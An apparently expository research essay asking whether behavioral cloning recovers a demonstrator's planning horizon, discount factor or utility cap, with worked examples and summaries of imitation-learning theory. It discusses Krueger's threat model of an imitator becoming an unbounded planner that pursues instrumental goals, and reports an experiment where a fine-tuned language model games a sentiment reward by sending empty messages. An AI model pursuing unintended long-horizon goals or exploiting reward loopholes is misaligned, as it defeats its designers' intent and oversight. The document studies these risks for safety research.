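# Can behavioral cloning recover the planning horizon and discounting of its demonstrator?

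## The question and the terms it needs

Behavioral cloning trains a model to imitate a demonstrator, which can be a person or a program. A learning algorithm uses records of what the demonstrator did in many situations to fit a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation. The trained model, called the clone, then acts in the demonstrator's place. Demonstrators often plan, but they may look only so far ahead, give distant payoffs less weight than near ones, or give no weight to further gains past some point. The training data contain only situations and actions, with no labels for these limits, so it is an open question whether the clone acquires them.

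David Krueger raised this as a safety question in a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He argued that training a flexible model, with a reasonable preference for simple explanations, to imitate human decisions should yield a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning. The approximation will probably not be exact. In his example, a person plans over a bounded number of time steps, or with a bounded utility function (a rule that scores how good each outcome is), and the model infers the planning without the bound. Imitation might therefore produce a system that plans toward ends its designers did not intend. Such a planner would probably adopt instrumental goals, meaning intermediate aims such as gathering resources that help with almost any final aim, and that would make it dangerous.

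A limited planning horizon can rule out actions that an agent's goals might otherwise favor. A purchasing manager who wants low costs and plans one quarter ahead does not buy up every warehouse in the region to squeeze competitors ten years from now, because the manager doesn't consider effects that far ahead. If the manager had the same knowledge and the same preference for low costs but no limit on the horizon, buying the warehouses might seem like a good purchase.

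Krueger added that the demonstrator need not be human, as long as planning over a long horizon describes its decisions well. He also listed reasons for doubt: a human demonstrator may have context that the imitator lacks, in which case the learned solution may look very different; the errors may be fairly harmless; and designers could restrict the model so that it cannot represent planning at all. He said he was quite uncertain about how much the problem matters. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, chiefly because they think a good imitator can distinguish human planning from unlimited planning.

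### What the clone sees

At each time step, the demonstrator is in a state, which describes its situation (for a robot, its position and the obstacles around it). The demonstrator takes an action, receives a payoff (called a reward in most of the literature), and arrives in a new state. A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a typical way to collect the data. A person steers an agent through a 3D environment with a keyboard, and a program stores the state and the chosen action at every step. The expert can also be a scripted controller or a previously trained policy. Such demonstrators are useful for this question because an experimenter who wrote the controller knows how far ahead it looks.

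Behavioral cloning then uses supervised learning to fit a model to the stored pairs. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, such as the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, which falls as the clone puts more probability on the actions the demonstrator took. That formula contains no payoff, horizon or discount. Two demonstrators who take the same actions in the same states produce identical training data, even if their reasons differ.

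Santana and many imitation-learning papers use "horizon" for the number of steps in an episode, which is the task length. The planning horizon is how many steps ahead the demonstrator looks when choosing an action. A demonstrator can look three steps ahead in a task that is a thousand steps long.

### Four kinds of limit

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define a planning horizon as full weight on every payoff fewer than H steps away and zero weight on all later payoffs. This window moves with the agent, starting one step later each time the agent advances a step.

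An agent with a deadline gives full weight to payoffs up to a fixed date and none afterwards; *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) suggests thinking of the agent as retired by then. At any single moment, an agent whose deadline is five steps away weights payoffs the same way as an agent with a five-step horizon that moves forward as it acts. Four steps later, the agent with the deadline has one step left to care about, while the agent with the moving horizon still has five.

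This difference can determine whether an agent follows its own plan. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop now for a payoff of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on. If its horizon covers only the present step and the next, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it moves on, intending to stop there. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never stops and never collects a payoff. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the agent abandons its plan without having learned anything new. An agent with a deadline does not have this problem, because the deadline stays the same whenever it plans.

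Discounting has no cutoff. The agent multiplies a payoff's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that a stream of payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent with γ = 0 counts only the immediate payoff. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a payoff of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. In the stopping problem above, an agent with γ = 0.9 values stopping after zero, one, two and three moves at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it moves twice, stops and collects 3/4.

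People often convert γ into a number of steps, called the effective horizon, with the formula 1/(1−γ). *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains the formula as the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. Murphy interprets discounting by γ as assuming a chance of 1−γ that everything ends at the next step, so the agent expects to last about 1/(1−γ) steps. A γ of 0.5 corresponds to 2 steps, 0.75 to 4, 0.875 to 8 and 0.998 to roughly 500. The conversion can mislead because rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, but a reward 20 steps away keeps 12 percent of its weight, so the agent will still pursue it if it is large enough.

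A utility cap is a level that utility never exceeds. It concerns the size of payoffs, not their timing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone enjoys each tablespoon of chocolate ice cream equally up to the 32nd and gets nothing from any more, so their utility reaches the cap abruptly. Utility can also flatten out and approach the cap without reaching it. The entry discusses both cases in connection with a gamble whose expected prize is infinite, and it reports Menger's 1934 argument that only an upper limit on utility resolves the paradox.

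### What "recover" can mean

Someone who asks whether a clone recovers the demonstrator's horizon or discounting could be asking for any of three things.

In the weakest sense of "recover", the clone reproduces the demonstrator's choices on the training distribution, meaning the situations the demonstrations cover, at the frequencies with which they occur there. Behavioral cloning trains for this directly, and a clone can achieve it without representing any limit on the demonstrator's planning.

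Recovery can also mean that an analyst can determine the parameter from the data, for example that γ = 0.9 or that the horizon is six steps. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses this problem by inferring the payoffs, and sometimes the planning method, that explain observed choices. Often several values remain possible even with unlimited data, and these values form the identified set. Behavioral cloning never reports a parameter, so recovery in this sense depends on the data and the analyst's assumptions.

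Finally, one can ask that the clone act as the demonstrator would in new situations where the limit matters. This is the requirement in dispute. Krueger's planner matches the demonstrations well enough, then causes harm when it is used. Cohen and Hutter likewise restate his argument as a claim about what an imitator does when asked to act.

A method that fails to determine the parameter may still succeed in new situations. Economists have studied this in models where people choose repeatedly among a few options while considering the future. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that data may fail to determine such a model and still determine how people would behave under changed conditions, if every version of the model consistent with the data predicts the same behavior. However, *Counterfactual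 Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a companion paper by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, finds that choice data determine only a narrow set of such predictions exactly.

Another question is what kind of thing the clone has learned. MacGlashan and Littman, introducing a method for inferring goals from demonstrations, contrast copying a mapping from states to actions with inferring the expert's intention and then planning from it. Copying takes little computation. Planning from the inferred intention takes more but works well in novel states. Krueger worries, in effect, that a flexible enough model trained only to copy ends up planning anyway, with the wrong limits.

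### A choice between now and later

Suppose every offer lets the demonstrator take 1 unit now or wait d steps for R units. In the recordings, the demonstrator waits for 2 units when the delay is 3 steps but refuses when it is 10.

If the demonstrator discounts, waiting for 3 steps means 2γ³ > 1, so γ is above 0.794. Refusing to wait for 10 steps means 2γ¹⁰ < 1, so γ is below 0.933. Any γ between these bounds fits both choices, which gives an effective horizon of about 5 to 15 steps. But a demonstrator who does not discount, and ignores everything beyond a planning horizon of 3 to 9 steps, makes the same two choices.

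More recordings help less than one might hope. If the demonstrator also waits for 2 units after 5 steps, γ must exceed 0.871 and the horizon must be at least 5. Both ranges shrink, and both explanations survive. As long as the prize stays at 2 units, each kind of demonstrator waits up to some delay and refuses beyond it, so no choice of delays will ever separate them. A change of prize will. Here is what happens when the offer is 100 units after 20 steps, with the discounted value of waiting in brackets:

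| Offer, against 1 unit now | Discounts with γ = 0.9 | No discounting, looks 6 steps ahead | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units after 3 steps | waits (1.46) | waits | waits |
| 2 units after 10 steps | takes 1 (0.70) | takes 1 | waits |
| 100 units after 20 steps | waits (12.2) | takes 1 | waits |

A clone trained on the first two rows could follow either of the limited rules with the same training loss. The two rules differ on the last row, and the training data don't determine which one the clone should follow there. That must depend on the learning algorithm or the model's design.

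This choice is hard to predict mainly because we don't know which kind of limit the demonstrator has. Someone who already knew that the demonstrator discounts could predict it for almost any γ between 0.794 and 0.933, since every γ above 0.7943 leads to waiting for the 100 units.

A choice at a fork like this one may also fail to narrow γ to a single interval. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) constructs two forks. In the first, the agent chooses between 10 now and 200 later, and the preferred branch changes once as γ rises, between 0.4 and 0.5. In the second, it chooses between 10 now and a gain of 50 one step later followed by a loss of 50 the step after that. The delayed branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An impatient agent declines it because the gain is too far off, while a patient one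 declines it because of the loss that follows. An observer who sees an agent take the 10 can therefore infer that γ is either below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, but not which.

### A choice between safe and large

For the utility cap, suppose one demonstrator's utility equals the prize up to 100 and stays at 100 for larger prizes, while another's equals the prize at every size. If every prize in the training data is 50 or less, and each demonstrator values each prize separately, the two agree on every choice in the data, including gambles, because their utility functions are identical over that range. They disagree when offered either a sure 100 or an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. The capped demonstrator takes the sure 100 because the gamble gives it an expected utility of 50, while the other gambles because its expected utility is 500.

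The assumption that prizes count separately matters. If the cap applies to the running total and the demonstrator already holds 80, small stakes are enough to distinguish a capped demonstrator from an uncapped one. Offered a sure 20 or an even chance of 50, the capped demonstrator takes the sure 20 because it brings the total to 100, while the gamble gives a total that counts as either 100 or 80, an average of 90. The uncapped demonstrator gambles because the average total is then 105, compared with 100 for the sure 20.

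A gradual cap on utility also affects choices between small prizes. Let the utility of a prize x be 100(1 − e^(−x/100)), which approaches 100 as x grows but never reaches it. A sure 24 then has a utility of 21.3 and an even chance of 50 or nothing has an expected utility of 19.7, so this demonstrator takes the sure 24, while one with linear utility would gamble. From choices between prizes of up to 50, we can therefore infer that the curve bends but not that it has a ceiling, since a curve that is identical up to 50 and then rises without limit fits those choices just as well.

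### Binding limits

A horizon, deadline, discount or cap is a binding limit if, without it, the same demonstrator would have made at least one choice in the training data differently. The refusal to wait 10 steps for 2 units is such a choice. A demonstrator with no limit would have waited, so a clone that plans without limits and has the same payoffs gets that example wrong, and training penalizes it. The data still don't determine which limit applies or what its value is. The abrupt cap at 100 does not bind when separate prizes are no larger than 50. In that case, the unlimited planner in Krueger's example fits the data perfectly, and would still do so with more data of the same kind.

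Whether a limit binds depends on the data as much as on the demonstrator. A deadline in 2040 does not affect decisions made in 2026 if all their consequences arrive within a week. Even when a limit does change a choice, that choice can give a clone very little to learn from. If the refusal that reveals the limit makes up one in ten thousand recorded decisions, a clone that gets it wrong every time still agrees with the demonstrator on 99.99 percent of the data.

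## What behavioral cloning guarantees and where the guarantee ends

### Unlimited data

Behavioral cloning usually minimizes the log loss, −log π(a|s), which equals log(1/π(a|s)). Over n recorded episodes of H steps each, the total is

Σᵢ Σₕ log(1/π(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ)),

where sₕⁱ and aₕⁱ are the state and action at step h of episode i. Consider one state s that comes up many times. If the demonstrator takes action a there with probability π*(a|s), the average loss in that state is

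Σₐ π*(a|s) log(1/π(a|s)) = Σₐ π*(a|s) log(1/π*(a|s)) + KL(π* ‖ π).

The sum on the right-hand side depends only on the demonstrator. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the clone's probabilities in s equal the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator refuses an offer 80 percent of the time, the best clone refuses it with probability 0.8.

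With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this holds in every state that the data cover. A lookup table with one entry per state is flexible enough, and *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains that the best table comes from counting how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. Suppose such a table is trained on the demonstrator who waits 3 steps for 2 units but refuses to wait 10. It will have one entry for waiting and one for refusing, but no discount factor or horizon. It still gets both choices right, because a binding limit changes the recorded actions, which the table copies. A state missing from the data adds nothing to the loss, so the table's entry for it could be anything.

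### Compounding error

With finite data, the clone makes some mistakes. One mistake can lead to a state the demonstrator never visited, where the clone has had no training and is likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can make the clone's losses grow with the square of the task length. If the clone errs with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visits, the bound on its loss beyond the demonstrator's is T²ε for a task of T steps.

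For example, suppose a clone driving along a cliff has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling off at each step. Over 100 steps, it loses 4.9 steps of driving on average. Over 200 steps, it loses 18.8, almost four times as many, because it has twice as many chances to fall and each fall loses about twice as many steps.

In this literature, "horizon" refers to task length, so a "horizon-free" guarantee means that the clone's loss doesn't grow as the task gets longer. It doesn't describe how far ahead the demonstrator or the clone plans.

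Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee of this kind for the log loss. Let R be the largest total payoff in an episode and |Π| the number of policies that the model can express. Suppose that the demonstrator's policy is one of them and involves no randomness. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the clone's expected payoff falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

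8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps in an episode. With a total payoff of at most 1, a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded episodes, the shortfall is at most 0.014 with 95 percent confidence.

The proof treats each episode as a single observation. Minimizing the log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most likely, and standard results on maximum-likelihood estimates limit how much the clone's episodes can differ from the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues use this to bound the chance that the two policies disagree anywhere in an episode. Both policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether the demonstrator or the clone is acting.

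The same argument limits the probability of any particular event. If the purchasing manager never buys up warehouses in episodes like the recorded ones, a clone with the numbers above does so in at most 1.4 percent of such episodes. This bound holds even if the clone is internally an unlimited planner, but only for episodes with the same length, surroundings and range of starting situations as the recorded ones.

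Task length matters again if every step can add to the payoff, so that R = H, because the bound then grows in proportion to H. If the model also learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with H too, which brings back the factor of H². A demonstrator with a deadline acts differently at different steps, so its clone needs the step number as an input, but using the same parameters for all steps avoids the extra factor of H. For demonstrators that act randomly, Foster and colleagues found cases with R = H where every learning method needs on the order of H² episodes.

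In experiments by Foster and colleagues, clones of a simulated walker and of an Atari player came about as close to the demonstrator's reward in long episodes as in short ones. Clones that had to close brackets in the correct order did worse on longer sequences, which they attribute to the demonstrator's policy getting more complex as the sequences get longer.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study a harder case, where the model cannot express the demonstrator's policy. For example, a model without memory might be trained to copy a demonstrator whose actions depend on the past. Even if the best policy the model can express differs only slightly from the demonstrator's, minimizing the log loss can select a different one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to task length. They prove that every training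 objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem.

Robots add another difficulty, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a clone's error can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that settles on its own after a disturbance. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two systems, and a smooth rule that imitates well in one can destabilize the other. In the paper's simulations, clones that committed to several actions at a time did better. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit to predicting actions from earlier states, because a clone that chooses single actions from a delayed state gets the same improvement.

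*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator that makes a random slip with probability η at each step. The designer wants a clone that performs as well as the demonstrator would without slips. With recordings alone, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to (1−η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps in the task. For η = 0.1, that factor is about 240 for a 50-step task and 46,000 for a 100-step task. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in states that the clone reaches. The ordinary guarantee still applies, but it compares the clone with the demonstrator as recorded, slips included. It does not extend to an improved demonstrator, such as one without slips or without its planning limit.

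### A deadline the clone cannot see

Suppose a demonstrator has exactly ten steps. At each step it either consumes, which initially gives a reward of 1, or invests, which gives no immediate reward but raises the reward for all later consumption by 40 percent. Its best plan is to invest in steps 1 to 7 and consume in steps 8 to 10, for a total reward of 3 × 1.4⁷ = 31.6. Switching to consumption one step earlier would give 30.1, and one step later 29.5.

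Suppose the recordings leave out both the step number and the accumulated investment, so that all ten situations look the same to the clone. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that when a demonstrator uses information the clone lacks, training produces the demonstrator's average policy over the situations that look alike. This demonstrator consumes in three of the ten situations, so the clone consumes with probability 0.3 at every step. Infinite data would not change this, as *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) points out.

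The clone consumes at the right overall rate but has no plan. It reproduces the demonstrator's ten actions in only 0.2 percent of episodes, and its expected payoff is 11.6. It also has no deadline, so it still consumes with probability 0.3 after a thousand steps. This distinguishes it from the unlimited planner that Krueger worries about, because a planner with these payoffs and no deadline would keep investing. A planner with a ten-step horizon that moves forward as it acts would also keep investing.

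Averaging can harm the clone's performance. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, one of four doors opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the demonstrator knows which is which. The clone picks among those three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. It would have done better to work out the code and get 1.

Memory can restore the missing information. Suppose the clone sees its own previous action. In the data, the demonstrator always invests first, invests again after six out of seven investments, and keeps consuming once it has started. The clone therefore starts by investing, switches to consumption with probability 1/7 at each later step, and never switches back. A clone that sees all its earlier actions can count to seven and copy the plan exactly.

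*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for tasks with a total payoff of at most 1. At each step, the best guess about the hidden state, given everything observed so far, has some probability of being wrong. A clone that uses its observations correctly loses at most twice the sum of these probabilities.

### A clock that shows a new number

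Now let the clone see the step number. With enough data it invests in steps 1 to 7 and consumes in steps 8 to 10, just as the demonstrator does. If someone leaves it running, it reaches step 11, an input that the training loss never scored. Here are three rules that all fit the recordings perfectly:

| Rule | Step 11 | Steps 18 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Consume from step 8 onward | consumes | consumes |
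| Consume only in steps 8, 9 and 10 | invests | invests |
| Consume when the step number ends in 8, 9 or 0 | invests | consumes |

The demonstrator's preferences don't settle the matter either. Its deadline has passed, so it gives no weight to anything from step 11 on and ranks all actions equally.

In a new task of 20 steps, the demonstrator would invest through step 17 and consume in the last three. None of the rules in the table produces that plan. A clock that counts down the remaining steps would help, because the rule "consume when three or fewer steps remain" fits the recordings and gives the right plan for 20 steps. But the clone would still have to learn that rule rather than another that fits equally well, and the guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't cover 20-step tasks when all the recordings have ten steps.

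### An imitator that asks the demonstrator

A clone that reaches an unfamiliar situation could ask the demonstrator what to do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method that does this during training, over repeated episodes, so that the clone's errors grow only linearly with task length. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a single run that never restarts, in which the demonstrator's choices may depend on everything that has happened so far.

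Their imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies, each with a prior weight, and uses Bayes' rule to update the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it ranks the policies by weight and keeps a top set. A policy belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it. If the policies in the set disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

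If one policy in the set invests with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.5, the imitator invests with probability 0.5, consumes with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. At step 11, if the top set contains all the rules in the table, the lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator is to choose it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy always stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that probability is at least 99 percent. They also prove that requests become rarer over time. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step has a finite expected value, even over an infinite run.

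Suppose an event, such as buying up every warehouse in the region, would have a very small probability p within the first t steps if the demonstrator made every choice. Their main theorem bounds the probability that the event happens when the imitator is running and the true policy stays in the top set. This bound goes to zero as p does and requires no knowledge of the demonstrator's horizon, discount factor or payoffs. But it is very loose, because for small p it shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log(1/p))³, and it contains a factor of 1/α³, which is a trillion when α = 0.0001.

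Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three demanding clients of a travel agency. The imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrator policies. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,300 called for a recommendation, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

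The theorem assumes that the true policy is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The designer also has to set α below the true policy's prior weight without knowing that weight, and the environment must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. The demonstrator must also remain available to answer queries. An ordinary clone cannot query the demonstrator, so at step 11 it has to split all of its probability between investing and consuming.

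### Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for new behavior

A standard Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities that the policies on its list give to an action, weighting each policy by how probable it is, instead of taking the lowest. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that such an imitator must leave some probability on behavior the demonstrator would never show. Their imitator considers every computable way of acting and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight.

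For every program that predicts the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some easily described event that has not happened yet, such as the clock showing 11, and then switches to a different policy. The new policy might, for instance, maximize some payoff with no deadline. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe the event and the new policy, the switching program starts with about a millionth of the original program's weight. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so no amount of that data changes the ratio. When the event happens, the imitator gives the new policy a probability of at least about one in a million.

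More data uses up some of the simple events, since an event that has already happened can no longer trigger a switch. But this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A one in a million chance matters little if the imitator only acts on its own predictions, but it matters more if a developer trains the imitator further with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Developers of language models often do this, and they penalize KL divergence from the original imitator to keep the model's behavior close to it. Switching to a policy to which the imitator assigns a one in a million probability adds about 14 nats of divergence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Most of this divergence occurs at the switch and very little afterward,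 so even a fairly strict penalty may allow a lasting change in behavior.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained a version of it to play a teacher in a chat, with the original model writing the student's replies, and rewarded the teacher when those replies had positive sentiment. Each chat had 256 tokens (pieces of text) and a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and each was scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the teacher's first few empty messages, and later ones added almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher was moderately successful at learning the same behavior. That budget corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain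 a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student.

This is good evidence that a model trained to predict human text can assign some probability to simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, and that further training can exploit this. It is weak evidence about planning limits, since staying silent takes no long-term planning. The theorem applies to an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and it gives only a minimum probability for the new behavior, so it doesn't show that an ordinary clone would be likely to drop its demonstrator's deadline.

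As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with the lowest-probability rule from the 2022 imitator. As long as the true policy is in the top set, any action the demonstrator would never take gets probability zero, and a model with any finite divergence budget cannot take it. The resulting system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such a system at the scale of a modern language model.

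## Why observed choices do not reveal a discount factor

A clone copies the demonstrator's choices without modeling the reasons for them. An analyst with the same recordings could instead try to infer the payoffs and the discount factor, then compute what the demonstrator would do in situations the recordings don't cover. Economists have tried this since the 1980s with models of repeated choice, and in machine learning the same problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they arrived at similar mathematics and share a basic difficulty, because many different payoffs can explain the same behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two fields' standard models are equivalent.

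The difficulty extends to the discount factor, γ. If the analyst places no restrictions on the payoffs, then for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some payoffs make a demonstrator with that γ behave exactly as observed. John Rust showed this in 1994 for a simplified model, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed it in 2002 for the model economists commonly use.

### Computing payoffs to fit any discount factor

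*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives a version of the argument that constructs the payoffs explicitly. In its model, a demonstrator who takes action a in state x receives a payoff u_a(x) plus a random taste for that action, which changes at every step and is hidden from the analyst. The random tastes explain why someone might choose differently on two visits to the same state. They follow a type-1 extreme value distribution, which leads to simple formulas.

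Let v_a(x) be the value of taking action a in state x, meaning the payoff now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The demonstrator then takes each action with probability proportional to e^(v_a(x)). The observed probabilities p therefore reveal differences in value:

ln p_a(x) − ln p_r(x) = v_a(x) − v_r(x).

Here r is a reference action, whose payoff the analyst sets to zero in every state. Let m(x) = −ln p_r(x), which is large when the demonstrator rarely takes r in state x and so must have better options there. The value of state x, before the demonstrator knows its tastes for that step, is V(x) = m(x) + v_r(x).

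Because the reference action pays nothing, its own value comes entirely from the next state. Let Q_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, which the analyst can estimate by counting. Then

V = m + γQ_r V, which gives V = (I − γQ_r)⁻¹ m,

where I is the identity matrix. Combining this with the differences in value gives the payoffs of every other action:

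u_a = ln p_a − ln p_r − γ(Q_a − Q_r)V.

Everything on the right-hand side except γ comes from the data. The analyst can pick any γ below 1, then compute V and the payoffs. A demonstrator with those payoffs and that γ takes every action with exactly the observed probability. More data of the same kind makes the estimates of p and Q more precise but does not narrow down γ.

### Two states and two actions

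Suppose there are two states. In each, the demonstrator can stay (the reference action) or switch to the other state. In the recordings, it stays with probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2.

Then m is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 in state 1 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 in state 2. Staying never changes the state, so V is m/(1−γ), which is 0.916/(1−γ) higher in state 2 than in state 1. The payoff for switching is therefore −0.916γ/(1−γ) in state 1 and 1.386 + 0.916γ/(1−γ) in state 2.

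| γ | Payoff for switching in state 1 | Payoff for switching in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.92 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | −8.25 | 9.63 |
| 0.99 | −90.7 | 92.1 |

All four demonstrators switch with probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. The one with γ = 0 is indifferent in state 1 because switching and staying both give no immediate reward and it gives no weight to future rewards. The one with γ = 0.9 places a high value on reaching state 2, where it can collect 9.63 by switching back, but the penalty of 8.25 for getting there offsets that value, so it is also indifferent.

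When a planning limit changes the demonstrator's choices, training penalizes a planner with the same payoffs and no limit. But a far-sighted planner with different payoffs can still match every recorded choice. In this example, a planner with γ = 0.99 (an effective horizon of 100 steps) fits the choices of a demonstrator who considers only immediate payoffs.

Economists usually deal with the problem by fixing γ at a plausible value, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that this often lacks an economic justification, since estimates of people's discount factors vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice. The alternative is to restrict the payoffs, for instance by assuming that an action has the same payoff in two states.

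### Demonstrators who always choose the same way

Many scripted controllers have no random tastes and always take the same action in a given state. Even an analyst who knows the payoffs may learn little about the discount factor γ from such a controller's actions.

Suppose leaving state 1 gives a reward of −1, leaving state 2 gives a reward of 2.5, and staying in either state gives 0. A round trip from state 1 has a discounted return of −1 + 2.5γ, which is positive when γ is above 0.4. A demonstrator with a γ above 0.4 switches states at every step. One with a γ below 0.4 leaves state 2 if it starts there and then stays in state 1 forever. The recordings can show only whether γ is above or below 0.4. A demonstrator with a γ of 0.41, which gives an effective horizon of 1.7 steps, takes the same actions as one with a γ of 0.99.

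This is typical of problems with finitely many states and actions. Such problems have finitely many rules that assign one action to each state, and the best rule changes only at isolated values of γ. Between two such values, γ can vary without changing any choice. The same rule can also be best on two separate intervals, as in the fork where a gain precedes a loss.

Random tastes usually help an analyst who knows the payoffs estimate γ, because they make the frequency of each action change gradually with γ. With the payoffs from the γ = 0.5 row of the table, a demonstrator with γ = 0 would switch in state 1 29 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

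If the rewards are unknown, a demonstrator without random tastes could have any discount factor γ. The analyst can always suppose that the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other. It then gets the maximum reward at every step, so its behavior is optimal for every γ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the analyst could also suppose that every action has the same reward in every state, which would make all behavior optimal.

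### When the distribution of tastes is unknown

The calculation for the two states used a known distribution of random tastes to convert a choice probability into a difference in value. If a demonstrator switches 80 percent of the time, the extreme value assumption implies that switching is better by 0.76 standard deviations of the difference in tastes. Assuming that this difference is normally distributed gives 0.84 instead. The data contain only the 80 percent, so the analyst has to assume a distribution.

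Abbring and Daljord report that Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, show that requiring payoffs to follow a simple formula no longer determines a single value of γ once the distribution of tastes may differ from the assumed one. If the distribution is unrestricted, apart from technical conditions on independence and continuity, the identified set for γ is the entire interval from 0 to 1.

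They apply their method to Rust's well-known model, in which Harold Zurcher, the manager of a bus fleet, decides each period whether to replace a bus's engine. Even with γ fixed, dropping the assumption about tastes allows payoff parameters five times as large as those that generated the data. If the payoffs also need not be linear in mileage, values that differ from the true ones by a factor of more than a thousand can fit the data.

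Norets and Tang also predicted how likely engine replacement would be after a change in the decision environment, and these predictions were much less sensitive. For most mileages, the range of probabilities consistent with the data was small compared with the sampling error in a realistic dataset. This result comes from one model, though, with γ held fixed.

### When the analyst knows the discount factor

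Knowing γ doesn't settle the payoffs either. Cao and colleagues study an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, which leads to the same choice probabilities as random tastes. They prove that the analyst can assign any value v(s) to each state s and still find exactly one set of payoffs that produces the observed policy:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

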